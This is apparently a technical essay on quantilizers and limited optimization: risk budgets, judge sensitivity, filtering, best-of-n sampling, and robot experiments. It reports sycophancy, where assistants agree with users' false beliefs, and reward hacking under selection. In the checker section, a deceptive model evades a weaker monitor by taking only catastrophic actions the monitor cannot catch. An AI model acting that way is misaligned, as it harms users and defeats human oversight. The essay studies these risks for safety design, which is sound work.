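Another reply is to limit the probability of each severity of harm instead of the average harm. Eshra and colleagues argue that measures of a language model's behavior should relate how severe an outcome is to how often it occurs. The quantilizer theorem applies here because it holds for any non-negative cost, including one that equals 1 when the harm exceeds a given size and 0 otherwise. So a quantilizer causes harms above any given size at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does, even when the expected cost is infinite.

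The designer sets a risk budget for each class of harm and chooses a q that satisfies all of them. Suppose the record covers a million independent runs, with some minor harms and nothing worse:

| Severity | Upper bound on the base rate | Risk budget | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (up to 1,000) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| Serious (1,000 to 1,000,000) | 3 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 |
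| Catastrophic (over 1,000,000) | 3 in a million | 1 in a million | none |

These bounds use 95% confidence, which is too low for such budgets, but higher confidence would only make the last column worse. The bound is the same for serious and catastrophic harms, since neither has occurred in the record. But the designer will tolerate much less catastrophic harm, so the catastrophic class determines how small q can be. Here it rules out even imitation (q = 1), which would take 3 million clean runs to permit. Permitting q = 0.01 would take 300 million.

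Separate budgets are still useful because they show which class of harm needs better evidence, which can come from sources other than sampling. If the agent physically can't cause a catastrophe, the last row can be dropped and q = 0.03 becomes defensible. Otherwise, the top class has no upper limit, and an accident that kills a thousand people counts the same in the budget as one that kills a billion.

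### Harms the judge cannot recognize

With enough draws, the designer in the first example would see the harm of size 1,000,000 and recognize it. But a larger sample doesn't help if the person or program judging the actions would score the harmful one as harmless.

The Alignment Research Center distinguishes between catastrophic actions that a checker is unlikely to catch and those it cannot catch when it discusses using a weaker, trusted AI system to check a stronger one. If the checker has at least a small chance of catching each catastrophic action, the measured rate will be too low but still higher for a dangerous model than for a safe one. As with incomplete incident reports, a judge who catches only one harm in five needs five times as many draws to support the same bound. If the checker has no chance of catching some catastrophic actions, and the stronger model can identify them, a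 deceptive model can take only those actions and look entirely safe.

One in five is a realistic figure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions, and the judge found only about a fifth of the patterns of defect. There is a standard correction for such errors, named after Rogan and Gladen, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

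true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, and specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and perfect specificity flags 10% of outputs, the true harm rate is 0.1/0.2 = 50%.

The correction fails where a quantilizer's designer needs it most. On one set of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to scale up. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that when a judge barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the corrected estimate becomes unstable. If the judge flags no outputs, harmful or harmless, the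 formula gives zero divided by zero.

Someone also has to measure the judge's sensitivity, usually by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If people miss the same harm the judge misses, they will label the harmful outputs as harmless, and the judge's misses will count as correct. A measured sensitivity of 99% therefore applies only to harms that people recognize.

One reason people fail to recognize harms is delay. If a building material causes illness after twenty years, a ten-year record contains none of the illness, however many buildings it covers. Another reason is that the harm may be spread too thinly to notice. Suppose every action in the first example makes the office air slightly worse, at a cost of 0.5. This harm isn't rare, and it adds 25 times the recorded average to the base cost. It is less dangerous than that figure suggests, because a quantilizer's selection can't multiply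 a cost that is the same for every action. But if the cheapest ways of saving electricity make the air much worse, the quantilizer will choose those.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found harms of both kinds in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. In about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one.

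Sharma and colleagues say their figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds. They saw only single conversations, so they would miss a user who acted on bad advice, regretted it and never came back to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs didn't express regret, apparently because they still held those beliefs. A judge who relied on complaints would have counted these conversations as successes.

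Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. A quantilizer that used user approval as its proxy utility would therefore tend to rank such conversations higher. If a base distribution distorted a user's beliefs in one conversation in 2,100, a 0.01-quantilizer could do so in up to 4.8% of conversations. If the true rate were ten times the measured one, the limit would be 48%.

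Tests before a release can miss even harms that developers have already identified. In *Expanding on Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release an update that made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. People at the company had already discussed sycophancy as a risk, but the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it.

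The hardest harms to recognize are the kinds that nobody has thought of. Repeating an observation doesn't correct a mistake that every observer makes. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than thirty years, although there are 46. The rare-event estimators described earlier have the same limitation, because someone has to define what counts as harm.

### Filtering the base distribution

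If a judge can recognize some harmful actions, the designer could remove them before the quantilizer chooses. Suppose a filter removes actions that account for 90% of the base cost but only 5% of the probability. A tenth of the cost remains, spread over 95% of the probability, so the new base cost is

0.10/0.95 ≈ 10.5%

of the old one. The quantilizer's limit falls by the same proportion, or the designer can keep the old limit and make q about 9.5 times smaller. This is a large gain for little loss of variety.

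The filter has to come before the cutoff. Suppose a 0.01-quantilizer draws from its usual slice first, a judge vetoes 90% of that slice, and the agent redraws until an action passes. The passing actions then share all the probability, so each becomes 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, instead of 100 times. Any harmful action the judge misses is therefore ten times as likely as it would be without the judge. If the filter comes first and passes 95% of the base distribution, an action becomes at most 1/(0.95 × 0.01), or about 105, times as likely as it was originally.

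A filter that removes 90% of the harm is plausible for harms that people can identify. Sharma and colleagues used a quick AI classifier to screen out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of those that human labelers considered relevant. But the 10% of harm that gets past a filter consists mostly of the harms that are hardest for it to detect, so running the same filter again removes little or nothing.

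The designer also can't use the same judge to measure the harm that remains. If the original base cost was 10 and the filter removed all the harm its judge could recognize, the remaining base cost is about 1.05. The judge's estimate will be 0, so the budget rule will permit any q. For a harm the judge can't detect, filtering slightly raises the base cost. The filter removes 5% of the actions, all of them free of that harm, so a base cost of 10 rises to about 10.5.

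A stricter filter could catch some harms that its judge doesn't understand. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a checker could question the stronger system, run its own experiments, and then flag any part of an action it still can't follow. If such a filter removed half of all actions and 99% of the harm, the base distribution's expected harm would fall to 2% of its original value. But a clever plan can be as hard to follow as a dangerous one, so the filter might also remove many of the best actions. The Center also points out that blocking an action can be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

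### When the argument itself is wrong

A designer who has set a cap, checked the judge and filtered the base distribution has an argument that the base cost is below κ. Ord and colleagues point out that the probability such an argument provides applies only if the argument is sound. The probability of harm is really

P(harm) = P(harm | sound)·P(sound) + P(harm | flawed)·P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious error, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about 100 times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of error. (In the example Ord and colleagues use, the risk given an error is one in a thousand, so the total is just over one in a million.)

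A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

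They also examine an argument that a particle collider, the RHIC, wouldn't destroy the Earth by creating a form of matter that converts everything it touches. Physicists used a calculation with about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Even if each step had only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The argument did contain an error, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions and ignored the selection effect that also defeats the survival argument about human extinction. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flawed argument's conclusion was true, but nobody knew that beforehand.

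The arithmetic resembles that for δ, the probability that a confidence bound is false. A larger sample can reduce δ, but it can't reduce the chance that the judge has a blind spot or the cap is wrong. For a quantilizer, this chance sets a floor under q. With a risk budget of one in 10,000, a claimed harm rate of one in a billion and one chance in a thousand of a flawed argument, the smallest permitted q depends almost entirely on how bad things would be if the argument were flawed:

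| Harm rate if the argument is flawed | Average harm rate | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | just over 1 in 10,000 | none |

If correct, the claimed harm rate of one in a billion would permit q = 0.00001. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would hardly change the table.

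A mistake in a risk estimate can mean the true risk is higher or lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. No known mechanism connects the two, so dropping the pencil is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, and the possibilities cancel. A quantilizer's designer can rely less on this argument. The cost function gives no credit for disasters prevented, as with butterfly effects, and there is a known mechanism for harm, because the agent searches for high scores on an objective that leaves things out.

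Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to find where it might fail. The theory behind a quantilizer is the 1/q theorem, whose proof is short and easy to check. The calculation includes the code that samples and ranks actions. If a sampling setting changed unnoticed, the agent would draw from a different distribution than the one the designer tested. The model is probably the weakest part. It includes the definition of harm, the cap, the judge's sensitivity and the assumption that the agent will face the same situations as those in the record.

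The best remedy Ord and colleagues offer is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. One argument in a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider was that any black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would lose their electric charge only under conditions physicists considered unlikely. If they kept their charge, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have been captured by stars and destroyed them. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

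A quantilizer's designer could combine a clean record with physical limits on what the agent can reach, since a flaw in one doesn't imply a flaw in the other. A second clean record scored by the same judge makes it less likely that sampling missed harmful actions by chance, but the chance that the judge overlooks a whole category of harm stays at one in a thousand.

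## Is there a quantile size that is both useful and safe?

The budget rule gives the smallest quantile size q that a designer can justify as safe. A useful q also can't be too large, because an agent that draws from most of the base distribution does little better than the people it imitates. A q that is both useful and safe exists only if the smallest justifiable q is no larger than the largest useful one.

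### The harm-to-success ratio

Suppose a fraction s of the base distribution γ succeeds at the task, and the proxy utility ranks every success above every failure. If q is larger than s, the quantilizer's slice also contains failures, so it succeeds with probability s/q. To succeed every time, it needs q to be as small as s. If the base harm rate is p, the quantilizer then does harm with probability at most

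p/s.

A designer who wants reliable success within a risk budget B therefore needs p/s ≤ B, so the rarer success is, the lower the base harm rate must be. With a budget of one in ten thousand, a feat that people achieve once in a million attempts requires a base harm rate of at most one in ten billion.

The last column of this table uses the earlier figure of 128,000/q clean trials, which makes the same budget cover the chance that the bound is false:

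| Base success rate (s) | Highest harm rate allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 256,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.28 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 12.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 128 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 128 billion |

At 38 million flights a year, the world's airlines would take more than 3,000 years to make 128 billion flights. In every row of the table, the record has to contain about 128,000 successes and no harm. Counting past outcomes therefore can't justify a reliable quantilizer for something nobody has ever done, such as curing a disease that has no cure.

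The designer could accept a lower success rate by raising q. At q = 100s, the quantilizer succeeds one time in a hundred, and the limit on harm is a hundred times lower than at q = s. But the limit on harm per success is still p/s, because raising q lowers the success rate and the limit on harm by the same factor. People who keep trying until one of them succeeds make 1/s attempts on average, so they also do harm an expected p/s times. In the worst case, a quantilizer is no safer than trial and error by the people it imitates, though it saves them the failed attempts.

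The ratio p/s counts all the harm in the base distribution, including harm done by failed attempts. If a fraction h of the successes do harm, a quantilizer with q = s does harm with probability exactly h, which can be much lower than p/s but can also be very high. *The murderous shortcut* (Thomas Kwa, 2024) considers an AI whose task is to cure cancer when most plans that would work are unsafe, and concludes that a quantilizer isn't enough in such cases. If h is above one half, p/s is too, and a smaller q can help only if the proxy utility happens to rank the safe successes higher.

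### A maximizer with a few bits of output

One critic argues that a q-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. That is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. The argument takes random strategies as the base distribution and has two halves:

- A random string of bits begins with any particular n-bit program about once in 2ⁿ tries. If the environment ignores the bits that follow, the best n-bit strategy makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of all random strategies. A quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ therefore does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
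- A maximizer could use a pseudorandom generator to make a numbered list of strategies. One of the first few times 2ⁿ entries is almost certain to be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and the maximizer needs only about n bits to give its number.

Both halves of the argument hold to within a fixed number of extra bits. Researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and mostly found this unsatisfactory, so the critic considers quantilizers a failure too.

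A quantilizer can be useful with only a few bits of selection because the bits measure improvement over the base distribution, which can be anything. Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee successfully half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer of their behavior does better than they do with only 2 bits of selection. It resembles a maximizer that can see four imitated attempts and choose which one to use, whereas a maximizer that had to describe the whole procedure in 2 bits would fail.

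The objection does succeed against a random base. If each n-bit plan has probability 2⁻ⁿ, the harm-to-success ratio depends mainly on which kind of plan is simpler to describe. Suppose the simplest plan that succeeds takes 1,000 bits and the simplest harmful one takes 990. Harm is then about 1,000 times as likely as success, which rules out every useful q. The harmful plan would have to be at least 14 bits longer than the successful one to fit a budget of one in ten thousand, and there is no known general reason to expect that.

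### Random and human base distributions

Random behavior seldom does much damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model. It calls a policy *uninformed* if it contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. The standard example is a neural network with random, untrained weights. A humanoid robot controlled by one would fall over and lie there, and a coding agent at an electricity company would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The paper describes this level of performance as useless but benign.

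In their model, catastrophe comes from competence. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective does worse than an uninformed policy unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. But the agent can beat the uninformed policies if something limits its optimization. Let P₀ be a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. The limited agent chooses the distribution P that maximizes

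λ·E_P[proxy reward] − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ sets how hard it optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher true value than P₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others.

This supports limited optimization in general, but it doesn't supply a quantile size. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer may have a different one. The improvement could also be too small to be useful, as with a robot that does slightly better than moving at random but still makes no coffee.

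Suppose that random motor commands scald someone once in a billion tries and make coffee once in 10³⁰. People with a joystick scald someone once in 100,000 tries and make coffee half the time. The random base's harm rate is 10,000 times lower, but its harm-to-success ratio is 10²¹, compared with one in 50,000 for the human base. With a harm budget of one in ten thousand, only the human base permits a useful quantilizer, so choosing the base with the lower harm rate would be a mistake.

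### Making success more common

The designer can also raise s by changing the task. An agent with wire and pliers has many safe plans that fully achieve the goal of making one paperclip, but if it is told to make as many paperclips as possible, there is always a more extreme plan for it to prefer.

Another option is to split a hard task into easier steps. If a project has ten steps and people get each one right a quarter of the time, they complete the project about once in a million attempts. An agent that applies q = 0.25 at each step could complete it every time, if the proxy utility ranks the right actions above all others.

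Over the whole project, the density ratio could still reach about a million. But suppose the base distribution's next step would do harm with probability at most p′ in every situation the agent reaches. Then each of the agent's steps does harm with probability at most 4p′, and the ten steps together do harm with probability at most 40p′. To guarantee that the total probability of harm stays below one in ten thousand, p′ has to be below one in 400,000, whereas quantilizing whole projects required a harm rate below one in ten billion.

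p′ is hard to establish. Only one person in 262,144 gets the first nine steps right, so ordinary records contain almost nothing about the tenth. The designer could give people projects with nine steps already finished and record what they do next, but those projects have to be in the state the agent would leave them in. If the agent got through its first nine steps by disabling nine safety interlocks, a test that started with all ten working would not reveal the danger.

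### How close selection comes to the worst case

The factor 1/q is only an upper limit. If the top fraction q contains a share w of the base cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly

w/q

times the base cost. When harm is unrelated to the proxy utility, the top 1% contains 1% of the harm and selection adds none. When all the harm is in the top 1%, the factor is 100. When the harm comes from clumsy actions that also score badly, selection removes it. In the office example with q = 0.1, the top tenth contained 1.0 of the base cost of 1.3, so the factor was 7.7 rather than 10.

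A simple model shows how strongly the factor depends on the link between harm and score. Let every action have a score and a hidden hazard level, which both follow bell curves and have some correlation. An action does harm if its hazard level is above a threshold, and the agent draws from the top 1% by score. The table shows how many times likelier harm becomes:

| Correlation of hazard with score | Base harm rate 1 in 10 | Base harm rate 1 in a million |
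|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 94 |
| Highest possible | 10 | 100 |

For the rare harm, a correlation of 0.5 produces more than half of the worst case. Even a correlation of 0.3, which would be hard to notice among ordinary actions, makes the harm 19 times more likely. Real hazards needn't follow bell curves, but the model is a reason not to assume that 1/q is very pessimistic for rare harms. Common harms can also mislead the designer. If they are accidents caused by clumsiness, they will become less frequent as scores rise, while a rare harm caused by clever shortcuts becomes more frequent.

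Some q may be both useful and safe if most actions are mediocre and harmless, a smaller group has high proxy utility and low hidden cost, and a very thin tail has the highest proxy utility but enormous hidden cost. If q is too large, the quantilizer samples mostly mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it samples little besides the harmful tail. For example, harmless successes might make up 1% of the base distribution, with a harmful tail of one in a million above them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then nearly always succeed and do harm one time in ten thousand, while one with q = 0.000001 would do harm every time.

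In an unfavorable plot, harm rises with proxy utility, and the only high-scoring actions are harmful. No q can then be both useful and safe, and the designer needs a better objective. But the designer can't see the harm axis, and so can't tell an unfavorable plot from a favorable one by looking at scores.

A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggested sampling from a lower slice, for example the 85th to the 95th percentile. This would remove the harmful tail in the favorable plot. But the density ratio depends on the width of the slice, so it is still 10 and the guarantee is no better, while the expected score is lower. Another commenter doubted that it would help much, since a lower slice usually contains bad actions too. A different proposal is to choose among all actions that score within a few percent of the maximum. This avoids mediocre actions, but the actions that qualify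 might be a vanishingly small part of the base distribution, so there is no longer any fixed limit on harm.

### Carey's quantilizers

Carey's 2019 experiments are an early test of whether quantilization beats imitation in practice. Besides pinball and the hopping robot, they included a car that has to get out of a valley. The car's true score depended on finishing quickly, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. Carey trained neural networks to copy the human runs with the highest proxy scores, selected from 901 runs for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

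An ordinary reinforcement learning agent got a high proxy score but a low true score in all three environments, and the quantilizers did better than it in each one. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation with the car, as they had in pinball, and clearly beat it only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01.

In the human runs of the robot, leaning forward (the proxy) correlated with good performance, so the top 1% of runs by proxy were also better by the true measure. The proxy was a good guide within the range of human behavior, even though maximizing it made the robot fall over.

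The failures are harder to interpret because the training sets were small. The top 1% contained about 38 runs for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball. (The paper's methods list only values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results include 0.1 and 0.01.) The experiments also used five random seeds per agent, too few to measure how often a rare harm occurs. They show that limited selection can beat both imitation and maximization, but not that any q meets a strict risk budget.

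### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use a close relative of quantilization called *best-of-n*. The system draws n outputs from a base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output when no two have the same score:

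P(a) = F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

Here F(a) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Their difference is γ(a), the probability of drawing a itself. The difference of the two nth powers equals γ(a) times a sum of n terms, none of which exceeds 1, so

P(a) ≤ n·γ(a).

Best-of-n can return an action only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the action's base probability. The same limit applies to a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times that of the base distribution.

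For the same limit, the quantilizer has a higher expected score than best-of-n sampling. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-100 averages about 0.990 and a 0.01-quantilizer averages 0.995. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 draws lands in the top 1%, so best-of-100 returns an action from outside it. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* calls best-of-n sampling simpler to build and almost as good.

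In return, best-of-n usually stays closer to its base distribution than a quantilizer does. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence from the base is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had often treated as exact. For n = 100 this limit is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The true divergence can be much smaller. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

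The harm-to-success ratio p/s applies here, but making success more reliable raises the upper bound on harm. The probability that at least one of n draws succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is about 63% at n = 1/s. Reaching 95% takes about 3/s draws, which raises the bound from p/s to 3p/s.

### Best-of-n in robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how best-of-n affects harm when the scoring is unreliable. The experiment used a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and ran it ten times on each of 60 simulated household tasks. The tasks had rules about how to grasp objects and about avoiding obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the policy proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator, the verifier, predicted what each sequence would do and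 scored it, giving safety and progress equal weight. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps and then chose again.

The researchers ran the verifier both without errors and with three kinds of error. One shifted the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimeters, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Over all 60 tasks, the results were:

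| Selection | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection reduced harm slightly even with faulty scoring. The theoretical limit is far higher, because a run could include 40 decisions, and choosing the best of 75 at each could make a particular run up to 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, times as likely.

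One reason for the gap is that the verifier was looking for violations, so selection removed many of them. A quantilizer's designer is more worried about harm the objective leaves out, and Khattar and colleagues measured something close to that. They counted the chosen movements that broke a rule although the verifier had predicted no violation. With position errors, and a selection method that considered only movements predicted to be safe, the count rose from 95 to 161 as the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75. With the two arm errors, under the ordinary selection method, the counts rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. So unseen harm did increase with selection, but much less than the number of proposals did. (Part of the first increase may come from 268 decisions that the count for 5 proposals excludes because none of the proposals looked safe.)

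Some tasks became much more dangerous with more proposals. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, going from 5 to 50 proposals raised violations from 40% to 80%. In the hardest tasks around human hands, with the arm too strong, violations rose from 10% to 18% between 30 and 75 proposals. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, but the second pattern also appeared with 18 repetitions per task. A good average over many tasks can therefore hide tasks where selection does harm.

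Choosing slightly less greedily usually helped. When the robot picked at random among the 75 proposals, with a strong preference for high scores, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% with the weak arm and from 9.5% to 7.2% with the strong one. Safe completion rose by more than four percentage points with both. No single degree of randomness was best for every verifier error, so a designer would need to know what was wrong with the verifier to choose the degree well.

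None of these robots would meet a strict budget. The base policy broke a rule in 10.3% of runs and completed at least 43.8%, so its harm-to-success ratio could be as high as 0.24. A quantilizer that chose among whole runs at q = 0.44 could guarantee only a violation rate below about 24%. The robots did better because their violations were not concentrated among the highest-scoring runs, but nobody could have known this from the base rate alone.

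### Measuring harm in the top fraction

The designer could measure harm directly in the top fraction q of the base distribution. A quantilizer draws only from this fraction, so its harm rate is the same and the bound needs no factor of 1/q. With a harm budget of one in ten thousand, including the chance that the bound is wrong, about 128,000 sampled actions with no harmful ones among them are enough at any q. Bounding harm through the whole base distribution at q = 0.01 takes 12.8 million.

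A designer with an imitator must still generate about 12.8 million actions to get 128,000 in the top 1%. But a computer can rank them by proxy utility, so people or other judges have to examine only those 128,000. If the actions come from human records, they have already happened, and the designer can also investigate the consequences of the highest-scoring ones. If they come from an imitator, the designer would have to carry them out to observe their real consequences, which amounts to deploying the quantilizer before establishing that it is safe.

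The measurement also covers only one slice, so it needs to be repeated if the designer changes the objective, the base model, the prompt or q, because the slice then contains different actions. A bound on the base distribution's harm rate is more flexible because the designer can use it with any objective and any q.

Trying several values of q on the same data also makes the bound for the chosen value less reliable. Prinster and colleagues point out that estimating the risk of many policies and then choosing the boldest one that looks safe favors policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. If a designer tests ten values at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is false could be as high as 50%. Dividing the allowed error δ among the ten values fixes this, and at the confidence required for a budget of one in ten thousand, it increases the required sample size by about 20%.

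The method of Prinster and colleagues avoids this bias because its guarantee accounts for how the limit is chosen. It needs the probability that each policy assigns to each action, which is available for many models but not for people. The guarantee also bounds only the average risk across situations, so the risk can be high in a rare situation if the others are safe enough. If the mix of situations changes after deployment, the designer may have to calibrate the limit again.

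A test of the slice can miss the harms that quantilization is meant to limit. Actions are in the slice because they scored highly on an imperfect objective, and a judge with the same flaws will rate them highly too. If people have some other reason to think the base distribution is safe, such as decades of experience with its consequences, the 1/q limit also covers harms that the judge can't recognize. A designer can test the slice directly for harms the judge can recognize and use the base-cost bound for the rest. The smallest defensible q then depends on how much unrecognized harm the base distribution might do.
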